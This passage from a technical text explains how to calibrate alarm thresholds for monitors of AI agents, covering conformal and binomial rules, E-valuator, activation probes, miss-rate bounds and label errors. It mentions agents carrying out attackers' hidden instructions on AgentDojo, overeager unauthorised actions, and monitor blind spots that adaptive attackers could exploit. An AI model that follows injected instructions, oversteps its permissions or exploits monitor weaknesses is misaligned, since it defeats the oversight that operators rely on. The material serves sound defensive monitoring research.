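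### One number per run

In earlier examples, the score estimated the probability that a run was sound, and a low score triggered the alarm. A suspicion score, such as one minus that probability, is simpler here, and the monitor raises an alarm when this score exceeds a threshold c. Let M be the highest suspicion score in a run. The monitor raises an alarm at some step exactly when M exceeds c, so the false-alarm rate is the probability that M exceeds c in a fault-free run. The operator can estimate this probability from the values of M in the fault-free calibration runs.

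Using the maximum avoids the problem of dependence between steps. An agent that repeats a failed delete command may produce ten high scores in a row, but the run still contributes only one value of M. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies this idea to agents that retrieve documents and call tools, only requires complete runs to be exchangeable. Within a run, each action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

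*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, sets two thresholds this way. The first is set from each safe run's highest overall risk score and determines when to hold the agent. The second is set from each safe run's highest score for immediate hazards and determines when to block an action, with a stricter limit on false alarms.

If scores drift upwards even in sound runs, a constant threshold can be needlessly high for early steps, because the last steps largely determine M. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot monitoring, compares the constant threshold with a band that changes over time. The average score of successful runs at each step sets the band's shape, and the spread of their scores sets its width. The successful runs' deviations from the average then determine how high to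 place the band, so that a new successful run stays below it with a probability of about 1 − α.

### A limit on the average false-alarm rate

Suppose the operator has 99 fault-free calibration runs and sets c to the highest M among them. If a new fault-free run is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 runs are ranked by M. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks first, which happens with probability 1%, or less if runs can tie.

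For n fault-free calibration runs and a limit of α, the general rule is to choose the lowest c that satisfies

(number of calibration runs with M > c, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the new run as if it were certain to trigger a false alarm. If R(c) is the share of calibration runs with M above c, the rule becomes

n/(n + 1) × R(c) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this form. If ties have zero probability, the average false-alarm rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary.

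The alternative is to calibrate every step separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that accurate calibration at each step does not guarantee accurate calibration for the whole run, because the steps depend on one another. Dividing α by the number of steps avoids this problem but requires far more data. For a limit of 1% over 120 steps, each step may raise a false alarm in only one run in 12,000, so the conformal rule needs at least 11,999 fault-free runs instead of 99. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both approaches for image generators, and a third, which checks the score at only one fixed step. The third needs no correction for repeated checks, but the monitor can raise an alarm only at that step.

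Conformal risk control also works for losses that take more than two values. For example, an operator could count a false alarm in an urgent task as 1 and one in a routine task as 0.2. The loss must be bounded, and raising the threshold must never increase it. The amount of work that a false alarm destroys breaks the second condition, because a higher threshold may delay the alarm until the agent has done more work. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one.

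The guarantee limits only the average error rate over calibration sets. In an experiment on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that a model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. For the monitor with 99 calibration runs, the actual false-alarm rate is above 1% for about 37% of calibration sets. With 999 runs, it is above 1% for about 46% of sets, although most of the excesses are then small.

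### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

Choosing a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on past data has the same weakness. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of which were sound. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%.

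To rule out most of these failures, the operator also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a false-alarm rate above α. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives a general method. For each threshold, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound that the true false-alarm rate exceeds with probability at most δ. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold at which the bound is below α and remains below it for every higher threshold. The verifier's training data may come from a different source, as long as the calibration runs match the runs in deployment.

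For a false-alarm rate, Tong and colleagues calculate the threshold from exact probabilities. They set c to the r-th highest M, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ.

Let q be the value that M exceeds in exactly a fraction α of all fault-free runs. The threshold c is too low only if it is below q, which requires fewer than r of the n calibration runs to have an M above q. If the runs are independent, the number with M above q follows a binomial distribution, and the formula keeps the probability that this number is less than r at or below δ.

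The most cautious usable threshold is the highest M in the calibration set, which corresponds to r = 1. It is too low only if all n runs fall below q, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum number of fault-free runs:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With fewer runs, no finite threshold has the guarantee, so the monitor must either never raise an alarm or be given a weaker limit. The table compares this minimum number of runs with the minimum for the conformal rule, which requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α.

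| Limit on false alarms per run | Fault-free runs needed for a limit on average | Fault-free runs needed for a limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

When one run in 10,000 is faulty, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real, as calculated in the opening section. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 fault-free runs, and someone has to check them all.

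A threshold set on the minimum number of runs is valid but may not be useful. With 299 runs and a limit of 1%, the monitor must use the highest M as its threshold. Its false-alarm rate then averages only 0.33%, and it catches fewer faults than the limit would allow. With 473 runs, it can use the second-highest M. With 999, it can use the fifth-highest, for an average rate of 0.5%, while the conformal rule uses the tenth-highest. Adding calibration runs therefore helps the monitor detect faults, even though all of those runs are fault-free.

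### Ties and wrong labels

These formulas work best when scores are finely graded. If 15% of sound runs reach the highest possible score, any threshold below that score gives a false alarm rate of at least 15%, so a monitor with a 10% limit can never raise an alarm.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts an agent's partial record into a small number of risk states. With false alarms limited to 10%, 25 of its 48 monitors raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state too often for any alarm threshold to meet the limit. The method worked better on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where one configuration caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

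Rounding can cause the opposite error. An earlier version of the PrefixGuard code was meant to set the threshold just above a calibration score, but low numerical precision made the two equal. Runs with that score then triggered alarms, which inflated the false-alarm rate of several monitors.

If a reviewer labels a faulty run as sound, its high M can push the threshold higher than the false-alarm limit requires. With the minimum number of runs, a single such mistake can determine the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) reduces this excess by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold, and proves that the true false-alarm rate still stays within its limit with high probability. The reverse mistake is a greater threat to the guarantee, because if reviewers tend to label suspicious-looking sound runs as faulty, these runs drop out of the calibration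 set and the threshold ends up too low.

### E-valuator

A threshold on the highest score leaves out most of a run's history, though a single bad score and a long series of fairly bad ones may deserve different treatment. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts the scores into an estimated likelihood ratio before taking the maximum. The paper defines a fault as a wrong final answer.

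For each step, they train a classifier that uses all the scores so far to estimate g, the probability that the run will succeed. If π is the share of successful runs in the training data, Bayes' rule gives the estimated ratio:

(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after the third step the classifier estimates a 20% probability of success. The ratio is then 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6, so the scores are about six times as probable in a failed run as in a successful one.

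If the ratios were exact, a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms by Ville's inequality, as it does for the e-processes in the previous section. Estimated ratios can be too high, so E-valuator trains the classifiers on half of the calibration runs and uses the other half to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio from each successful run in the second half, then applies the binomial rule to these values. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the classifiers are poor, but the monitor then misses more faults.

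In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit on the false-alarm rate to 0.9α and δ to 0.1α, so the average rate over calibration sets is at most α. For α = 1%, this requires at least 765 successful runs in the half that sets the threshold. An operator who wanted only the average limit could apply the conformal rule to the same ratios with 99 successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of other questions. The runs came from Aviary and OctoTools, two agents that call tools, and from Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave a probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, they used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

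E-valuator's measured false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, with α = 0.4.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Failed runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw verifier, with an alarm if the estimated probability of success falls below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
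| Verifier score with a threshold set by the binomial rule | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Estimated ratios with a randomised version of the 1/α threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The raw verifier tied with the 1/α threshold for the most failures caught, but it interrupted 60% of successful runs. With the binomial rule, the verifier stayed well within the false-alarm limit but missed 64% of failures. It caught fewer failures than E-valuator partly because it raised fewer false alarms than the limit allowed. If the operator chose at random between the two verifier thresholds, using the raw one about 40% of the time, the false-alarm rate would match E-valuator's 31%, but the monitor would catch only about 55% of failures, compared with E-valuator's 78%. The history of scores therefore contained useful information that the lowest probability of success did not.

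A false-alarm limit of 40% is far too high for most operators, and this comparison does not show how the methods would rank at 1%. The verifiers were also weak. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a verifier's score ranks a random faulty run as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the two verifiers' average AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 across the six datasets.

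E-valuator also stopped failed runs earlier on most datasets. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took 5.5 steps on average with α = 0.3, while the other methods took at least 6.8. In one setting, stopping runs early reduced the agent's token use to 84% of its usual level, but also reduced the share of problems it solved from 57% to 49%.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the runs to which it gives a 20% chance of success do succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues used the calibration runs to correct the verifier's probabilities in this way, but the corrected monitor still broke its false-alarm limit. Inaccurate probabilities therefore don't fully explain the raw verifier's 60%.

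In the paper's example, a well-calibrated verifier gives 99,000 of 100,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. In the first group 495 runs succeed, and in the second 500 do. A monitor that raises the alarm whenever the chance is 1% or less stops every run in the first group, including the 495 that would otherwise have succeeded. Since 995 runs succeed in total, the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

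Calibration limits the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded, which here is 0.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops, which also depends on how common successful runs are. The example is extreme because 99% of runs fail. If most runs succeed, a single check with a well-calibrated score at a threshold of α keeps the false-alarm rate near or below α.

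Repeated checks can break the limit even then. Suppose that 9,010 of 10,000 runs are sound. At each of 120 steps, the verifier gives a 1% chance of success to all 990 faulty runs and to ten sound ones, and a 100% chance to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated at every step. But if the ten sound runs are different each time, 1,200 sound runs get a 1% score at some step, and a threshold of 1% gives a false-alarm rate of 13%. A threshold set on run maxima accounts for the repeated checks automatically.

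### One fixed threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether E-valuator's added complexity is necessary. They applied a single threshold to the verifier's score and set it in two ways, by conformal risk control and by an upper confidence bound. They compared both with two versions of E-valuator, one with a calibrated threshold and one with a threshold of 1/α.

Their first test used solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each reasoning step. The fixed thresholds and the calibrated E-valuator kept false alarms within their limits. E-valuator with a threshold of 1/α raised too many false alarms on Mistral's solutions at both the 5% and 10% limits. Sadhuka and colleagues had found similar breaches with a randomised version of this threshold on four of their six datasets. The inequality behind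 the threshold is valid only for exact ratios, and the monitors in both studies used estimates.

The fixed threshold based on a confidence bound caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. Conformal risk control caught more than the confidence bound, as expected from its weaker guarantee. Both fixed thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, much earlier than either version of E-valuator.

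This seems to contradict the result of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator was faster on the same dataset, but the two studies used different agents and verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged the delay only over the faulty runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder cases near the end of a run has a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. Their comparison supports trying a fixed threshold first, but does not establish that it would be faster on the same set of faults.

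Two further datasets suggest when each approach works best. FineHarm contains harmful and harmless responses, and its verifier was trained specifically to detect harm word by word. On this dataset, the fixed thresholds caught more of the harmful responses than any other method, close to 100%. The other dataset consists of conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Its verifier, Llama Guard, was not trained for this task, and the calibrated E-valuator caught the most, though fewer than 80%. One plausible explanation is that combining many scores helps most when each is weak. The fixed thresholds were again faster on both datasets.

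The verifier mattered more than the choice between these methods. On Mistral's solutions, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with Mistral's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. Calibration kept the false-alarm rate within its limit for both signals, but it could not make up for the information that the word probabilities lacked.

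### Activation monitors for agents

Gao examined whether probes of a model's internal activations can support alarms with such guarantees. The study covers four settings. In one, the monitor predicts whether an input is high-stakes, and in another, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The other two involve agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool results, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a browser agent will fail its task.

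Before setting a threshold, Gao defines the alarm unit, which is one opportunity for a false alarm. On AgentDojo, the unit is an attack case that the agent attempts ten times, to represent a system that retries tasks. The monitor takes the highest score among the attempts in which the agent did not carry out the attack. If this score exceeds the threshold, the case counts as one false alarm, however many attempts triggered it. The same case can also count as a detection if an unsafe attempt triggered an alarm.

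The threshold follows an equivalent form of the binomial rule with δ = 5%. The monitor raises an alarm only if a score is strictly above the threshold, so ties cannot break the guarantee. If there are too few sound units, the monitor abstains. The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text.

| Setting | Sound units for calibration | False alarms and detections at a 5% limit | False alarms and detections at a 10% limit |
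|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.7% and 64% | 2.3% and 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 2.4% and 72% | 9.1% and 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% and 2.6% | 20% and 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench's test set alone has 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but many runs are variants of the same task, so Gao counts each task template as one unit. The calibration set has only 23 sound templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Reporting its false-alarm rate as zero would therefore be misleading.

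A high AUC did not ensure useful alarms. One AgentDojo monitor, based on average activations, had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts but, at the 5% limit, detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, but a strict limit on false alarms leaves only the highest ones. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. Similar training for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

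The 20% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is twice the limit. A monitor that used activations alone raised false alarms on 14 of 75 sound cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The excess therefore probably arose because the calibration cases, which involved different user tasks, did not represent the test cases well enough, rather than because of a fault in the binomial rule.

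The results also depended on the alarm unit. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% limit was 12% instead of 20%, and the monitor detected 64% of unsafe cases instead of 58%. Gao repeated this with each of the ten attempts, and only four of them left enough sound calibration cases for a 5% limit. The figures for ten attempts therefore do not apply to an agent that tries each task once.

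False alarms can stay within the overall limit and still fall mostly on one group of users. At the 5% limit, a monitor that read only the visible text raised two false alarms, on 2.7% of sound AgentDojo cases. Both came from tasks in the Slack messaging service, where they affected 14% of sound cases. Setting a separate 5% limit for each group would require at least 59 fault-free calibration runs per group.

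## Bounding missed faults when examples are scarce

A threshold set on fault-free runs bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. In Gao's tests, one monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms detected none of 38 unsafe cases. The same calibration method can bound the miss rate if the operator applies it to faulty runs, but these are much harder to collect.

### Calibrating on faulty runs

Let M again be the highest suspicion score in a run and c the alarm threshold. The monitor misses a faulty run exactly when M is at or below c. To keep the average miss rate at or below β, the operator takes n faulty calibration runs and chooses the highest c that satisfies

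(number of faulty runs with M ≤ c, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β.

The binomial rule from the previous section can also limit the rate of missed faults with 95% confidence. The minimum sample sizes are the same, so a limit of 10% requires at least 29 faulty runs. With fewer, only a monitor that flags every run is guaranteed to meet the limit.

This version counts a fault as caught even if the alarm comes after the damage. An operator who needs the alarm by a deadline can compute M from only the steps before that deadline, but must then know when each fault began.

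Schirmer and colleagues tested miss-rate calibration on solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit for both models, whether the researchers limited its average or used a confidence bound. Strict limits led to many false alarms, and more for Claude than for Mistral. The false-alarm rate is a share of correct solutions only, so Claude's larger number of correct solutions, which Schirmer and colleagues note, can't alone explain the difference. Claude's mistakes may look more like its correct work. Claude also makes fewer mistakes, about 100 in 1,000 solutions compared with Mistral's 740, and a smaller sample of faulty solutions requires a more cautious threshold.

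They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a limit on missed faults. They left E-valuator out of this test because its guarantee covers only false alarms, although the rule above would work on E-valuator's ratios as it would on any other score.

### What 60 faulty runs can show

Suppose a monitor catches all 60 faulty runs in its calibration set. If its true miss rate were β, this would happen with probability (1 − β)⁶⁰, which is 5% when β is 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore 4.9%. One miss in 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.1%.

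If one run in 10,000 is faulty, an operator who reviews runs at random has to read about 600,000 of them to find 60 faults.

The bound covers only faults drawn in the same way as those 60. A type of fault that makes up 1% of the source will be absent from 60 random draws 55% of the time. The monitor could miss every fault of this type without exceeding the 4.9% bound. If it does, and this type later makes up half of all faults, the monitor will miss at least half of all faults.

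### Meeting both targets with one threshold

An operator who wants to limit both errors can calculate an upper bound on each at every candidate threshold, and accept a threshold only if both bounds meet their targets. If no threshold qualifies, the operator should report that the targets cannot be met for this score with the available runs.

Trying many values for a threshold gives more chances to accept a bad one by luck. If the operator is setting only one threshold, c, the correction for this is small, because raising c can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. All values of c that break the false-alarm limit lie below a certain point. If the calibration runs make any of them look acceptable, they also make the values just below that point look acceptable, so one allowance for error covers them all. A second allowance covers the values that miss too many faults. For 95% confidence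 overall, the operator can therefore calculate each bound with 97.5% confidence, however many values they try.

Suppose the limits are 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, and the operator has 300 fault-free runs and 100 faulty ones. The table compares two invented verifiers that raise the same number of false alarms, and shows each count followed by its upper bound.

| Threshold | False alarms in 300 sound runs | Strong verifier: misses in 100 faulty runs | Weak verifier: misses in 100 faulty runs |
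|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 (6.9%) | 1 (5.4%) | 6 (12.6%) |
| 0.6 | 6 (4.3%) | 3 (8.5%) | 10 (17.6%) |
| 0.7 | 2 (2.4%) | 6 (12.6%) | 15 (23.5%) |

For the strong verifier, the operator can accept a threshold of 0.6. At 0.5, the observed false-alarm rate is only 4%, but its upper bound is above the limit. No threshold works for the weak verifier, including those not in the table, because any threshold below 0.5 gives at least 12 false alarms and any threshold of 0.5 or higher gives at least six misses.

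An infeasible result may be due to too few faulty runs rather than a poor score. With 100 faulty runs, the 10% limit allows at most four misses, so a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% passes only 44% of the time. With 300 faulty runs, it would pass about 88% of the time. If more runs do not help, the operator needs a better score or more observations, though the information limit on both errors still applies. These bounds do not cover relaxing a target after seeing the counts, because that is a further search.

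Monitors with several settings, such as a separate threshold for each stage of a run, need a more general correction. *Learn then Test* (2021) tests the hypothesis that each candidate setting's error rate is too high. It keeps the settings for which it can reject this hypothesis, while limiting the probability of keeping even one bad setting. The simplest way to limit that probability is to divide the 5% allowance by the number of settings. With 1,000 settings, the minimum number of faulty runs for a 10% miss limit rises from 29 to 94.

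The choice of test matters more when faults are scarce. The algorithm in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) can use a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality,

p = exp(−2m(α − R)²),

where m is the number of runs, α the target and R the observed error rate, if R is below α. This formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it wastes information when the only outcomes are a catch and a miss. After no misses in 60 runs, it gives p = 0.30 for a target of 10%, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.002. With Hoeffding's formula the operator would need 150 faulty runs without a miss instead of 29. The paper also allows the tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus version, which Schirmer and colleagues used.

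### Measured trade-offs on agents

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each run to a sequence of activities such as "edit" and "search", and build a small automaton from the observed transitions. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, exceeds a threshold. They used 1,600 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, to build the automaton and set the thresholds, and 400 to test the monitor.

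They report precision, the share of alarms that are real, instead of the false-alarm rate. Since 84.3% of the test runs failed, there were about 337 failures and 63 successes. These figures give the number of successful runs that were flagged.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failed runs caught | Precision | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 45 of 63 (71%) |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 23 of 63 (37%) |
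| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 6 of 63 (10%) |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0 of 63 |

A precision of 86.4% is only slightly higher than the 84.3% that a monitor would achieve by flagging every run. At the lowest threshold, the monitor interrupts 71% of successful runs. At the highest, it raises no false alarms but misses 89% of failures. Because there are only 63 successful runs, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at that threshold is 4.6%. None of the four thresholds comes close to meeting both the 5% and 10% limits.

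A version with two rules caught 95.5% of failures. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of failures caught, was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 for flagging every run. Results on other datasets were mixed. In tau2-bench's airline tasks, where fewer runs fail, the monitor's alarms were 1.27 times as likely to be correct as random alarms. In the retail tasks, they were slightly less likely to be correct.

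*PrefixGuard* also found that a monitor can rank well without raising useful alarms. After each step, its main monitors estimate whether a run will fail within the next three steps. The May 2026 version measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across alarm thresholds. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. The table shows the results on web tasks (WebArena) and command-line tasks (TerminalBench), with a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms on calibration runs.

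| | WebArena | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.900 | 0.557 |
| AUPRC of a random score | 0.363 | 0.070 |
| False-alarm rate in testing | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Failed runs with an alarm | 28.7% | 96.5% |
| Failed runs with an alarm before the final window | 0.7% | 17.8% |

WebArena's high AUPRC comes partly from its short runs, which average 8.6 steps, so a large share of all steps falls close to a failure. Also, 92% of its runs fail, so if failed and successful runs are about equally long, roughly seven in eight negative cases are early steps of failed runs. A monitor can therefore rank well by telling late steps from early ones, without telling failed runs from successful ones. The alarm threshold, however, depends only on the scores of successful runs.

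A later version of the study used a larger WebArena set, with 135 successful and 469 failed test runs, and counted only alarms before the last step. The monitor trained on the three-step window caught 51% of failures, and on average 3.5% of the run remained when the alarm was raised, counting missed failures as zero. Training it to predict failure at any distance raised the share caught to 66% and the average remainder to 40%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The training target therefore has a large effect on how early the alarm comes.

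A monitor can also have a low miss rate but raise its alarms late. One baseline, which measured how unusual the record of tool calls was, caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, with false-alarm rates of 7–10%. On average, it raised the alarm with only 4–8% of the run left.

In the later version, every task in the test set also appeared in training. The results therefore come from new runs of familiar tasks, and an agent's failures on new tasks could look different.

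### Leaving some runs undecided

If no single threshold meets both targets, the operator can use two. The monitor stops the agent when the score exceeds the upper threshold and refers the run to a person when the score lies between the two. The operator uses fault-free runs to set the upper threshold, which limits automatic false alarms, and faulty runs to set the lower one, which limits missed faults. With enough calibration runs, this always works in principle, though the range of scores referred to a person may be very wide.

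For the weak verifier above, the upper threshold could be 0.6, which gives six automatic false alarms in 300 sound runs. Suppose a lower threshold of 0.4 misses three of the 100 faulty runs, and 45 sound runs score above it. The band between the thresholds then contains 39 sound runs and seven faulty ones. The bounds are 4.3% for automatic false alarms and 8.5% for missed faults, and both meet their targets.

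If the reviewer of these 46 runs clears two of the seven faulty ones, total misses rise to five, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 11.3%. If the reviewer also stops three of the 39 sound runs, total false alarms rise to nine, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 5.6%. The whole system would then fail both targets, although the monitor's own decisions still meet them. Because the band sends the difficult runs to a person, a guarantee for the whole system requires measuring that person's errors too. The reviewer doesn't see the three faults below the lower threshold or the six sound runs above the upper one, so those errors remain.

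Rare faults make the review harder. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, the reviewer would receive about 130,000 sound runs and seven faulty ones from every million runs. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that people would not read these runs carefully. While the reviewer decides, the agent must either wait or continue and perhaps do damage.

Cho and colleagues suggest using their strict threshold for automatic resets and their loose one to alert a human operator. On the 400 SWE-agent test runs, this would automatically reset 38 failures, send 294 runs to the operator and miss another 50 failures.

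### Where faulty runs come from

Natural failures are plentiful on benchmarks, but in most of them the agent just did not complete its task. A monitor that detects a coding agent stuck in a loop may not detect one that confidently deletes a shared branch. Faults recorded in deployment are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from 52 overeager actions in real sessions, which implies nine misses and a 95% upper bound of about 28% on the true miss rate.

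The operator must also find faulty calibration runs through a search that does not depend on the monitor, such as random reviews or an audit of damaged systems. If the operator finds them through the monitor's alarms, the monitor has caught every fault in the sample, so its measured miss rate is zero.

Injected faults are easier to obtain than real failures. An engineer who alters an agent's commands, as Cao and colleagues did when they rotated a robot's movements, knows exactly when the fault began. But the altered runs may be much easier to recognise than real failures. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps in runs, their automata rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. Yet the share of a real run that the automaton could replay predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. An operator who calibrated this score on shuffled runs would get a very low bound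 on missed faults, even though the monitor could not tell real failures from successes.

Red-team runs, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, are useful when the operator expects attacks. Schirmer and colleagues use red-team conversations, labelled with a rating of each attack's success. Such runs cover the attacks that the testers thought of, but leave out faults that arise without an attacker and attackers who have studied the monitor and adapted to it.

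Pooling the sources does not remove these gaps, because the mix in the calibration set is unlikely to match the mix in deployment. The operator can instead calculate a separate bound for each source, but these bounds are looser because each uses fewer runs. With 20 runs from each of three sources and no misses, the bound for each source is 13.9%, compared with 4.9% for the pooled set.

Repeated attempts at one task provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the 60 faulty runs are ten attempts at each of six tasks, and all attempts at a task tend to fail in the same way, the evidence may be closer to six independent runs. With no misses in six runs, the upper bound on the miss rate is 39%.

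### When the labels are wrong

Sound runs that reviewers wrongly label as faulty make the miss rate look too high, because the monitor correctly raises no alarm on most of them and each one is counted as a miss. Suppose 5% of the runs in the faulty set are sound. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would appear to miss nearly 10% of faults. The operator would lower the threshold unnecessarily and get more false alarms, but the limit on misses would still hold.

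Labelling faulty runs as sound makes the estimated miss rate too low if reviewers and the monitor overlook the same faults. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 100 faulty runs, and reviewers label 15 of those 20 as sound. That leaves 85 runs labelled faulty, of which the monitor missed five, an apparent miss rate of 5.9%. The 95% upper bound is about 12%, well below the true rate of 20%. Collecting more runs with the same reviewers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

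Shared blind spots are a particular concern when one language model labels the runs and another scores them. In the MATH experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the labels by comparing each final answer with a known solution, so it did not have to find the error in the reasoning. Few agent tasks have such an answer key. For an unauthorised action, the closest substitute is often evidence that the monitor doesn't use, such as server logs or the state of the files after the run.

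## Dependent steps and learned scores

An operator can use labelled runs to set a threshold for any score. The earlier formulas for evidence and delay, however, assume that each step provides independent evidence and that the monitor weights it by its exact likelihood ratio. An agent's steps are rarely independent, and a score learned from data at best approximates the likelihood ratio.

### Why an agent's steps depend on each other

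An agent chooses each action after reading its earlier actions and their results. If it wrongly concludes at step 3 that it is working on a test database, that mistake can affect every later command. Users and tools also react to what the agent has done. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) therefore treats a series of interactions as one process, in which the probability of each response depends on the whole history before it.

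The monitor also makes the scores depend on one another. At step 40, a verifier rereads the 39 steps it has already scored, along with the new one. If it misread a sentence at step 10, it will probably misread it again. Sadhuka and colleagues note that such scores are generally not independent samples.

Asking the same verifier several times about one step does not help much either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each faulty answer as having its own probability of being accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of faulty answers. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept the same faulty answer three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if it has a blind spot for 5% of faulty answers and always accepts those, at least 5% will pass however many times the operator asks. According to the paper, an operator can measure this blind spot only on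 the agent's own errors, not on artificial ones.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of payment checks that compared a rule counting independent sources of evidence with rules counting votes. At equal safety, the rule based on sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

### What double counting does to a guarantee

Suppose a monitor receives every observation twice, for example once from the agent's transcript and once from a log of the same command, and treats the copies as independent. Its calculated likelihood ratio is then the square of the true one, so the calculated ratio reaches Wald's upper threshold of 90 when the true ratio is √90, or about 9.5. The guaranteed bound on the false alarm rate is one divided by the true ratio at the alarm, so it rises from 1/90 (1.1%) to 1/9.5 (10.5%).

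In the warning-flag example, where flags appear on 5% of normal steps and 20% of faulty ones, two flags within the first five steps now trigger an alarm, whereas without the copies it took four within the first ten. Summing the probabilities of all sequences that lead to an alarm gives an actual false-alarm rate of about 7% for the one-sided test, compared with 0.7% when the monitor counts each flag once.

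Exact copies are easy to correct, because the operator can raise the threshold to 90², or 8,100. Partial dependence is harder. Suppose flags are as common overall as before in each kind of run, but now they cluster:

| | Sound run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flag after a quiet step | 3% | 10% |
| Probability of a flag after a flag | 43% | 60% |

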